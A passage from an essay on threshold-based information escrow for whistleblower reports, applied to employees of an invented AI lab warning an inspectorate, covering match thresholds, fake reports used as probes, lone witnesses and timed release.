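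Arun and colleagues let each source choose a threshold. If three matching reports have thresholds of two, three and five, all stay sealed. When a fourth arrives with a threshold of three, the system releases it along with the first two, but the report with a threshold of five stays sealed. Arun and colleagues suggest that a source accusing an employer or a government might want 50 matching reports, or even 5,000. At the invented lab, any threshold above twelve would seal the report permanently, and the source may not know how many people share the secret.

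### Fake matches and lone witnesses

Arun and colleagues warn that every escrow is open to probing, because the accused can submit a fake report and see whether it unlocks a real one. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger found that Callisto's lawyers check each matched report before doing anything else, because assailants often enter their own details. Ayres and Unkovic would discourage such tests by preventing people from withdrawing a deposited report for a year or two. Arun and colleagues propose tying each report to a real identity, which the authorities learn after a match. This may deter a harasser who fears the law, but not an employee who submits a fake report on government orders. It would also give the inspectorate the names of its genuine sources.

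Proof that matching reports come from different employees doesn't help either, because the lab can order several loyal employees to write. The inspectorate can still keep the lab from learning whether a colleague has reported. It should send every depositor the same acknowledgement and never mention a match. Callisto's lawyers contact users after a match, which here would tell the loyal employee at once that a colleague had written. If the inspectorate doesn't reveal matches, a fake report would only let the triage unit read the real one sooner than its author wished, and the unit could treat the pair as a single unconfirmed report.

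No threshold setting helps when only one person ever reports. Even if each of the other eleven people has a 5% chance of making a deposit, the first depositor has a 57% chance of never being matched. Meanwhile, the training run finishes without the inspectorate knowing that someone had deposited a warning.

The source should therefore choose a date when the report is either opened without a match or deleted. For a training run with five weeks left, that might be two weeks away. The inspectorate's own evidence could also count as a match. If an analyst finds unexplained power use at the lab, two senior officials could approve a deposit under the lab's tag, which would unseal the source's report without a second witness. They would need to do this rarely, because deposits under every lab's tag would unseal every report and defeat the purpose of the escrow.
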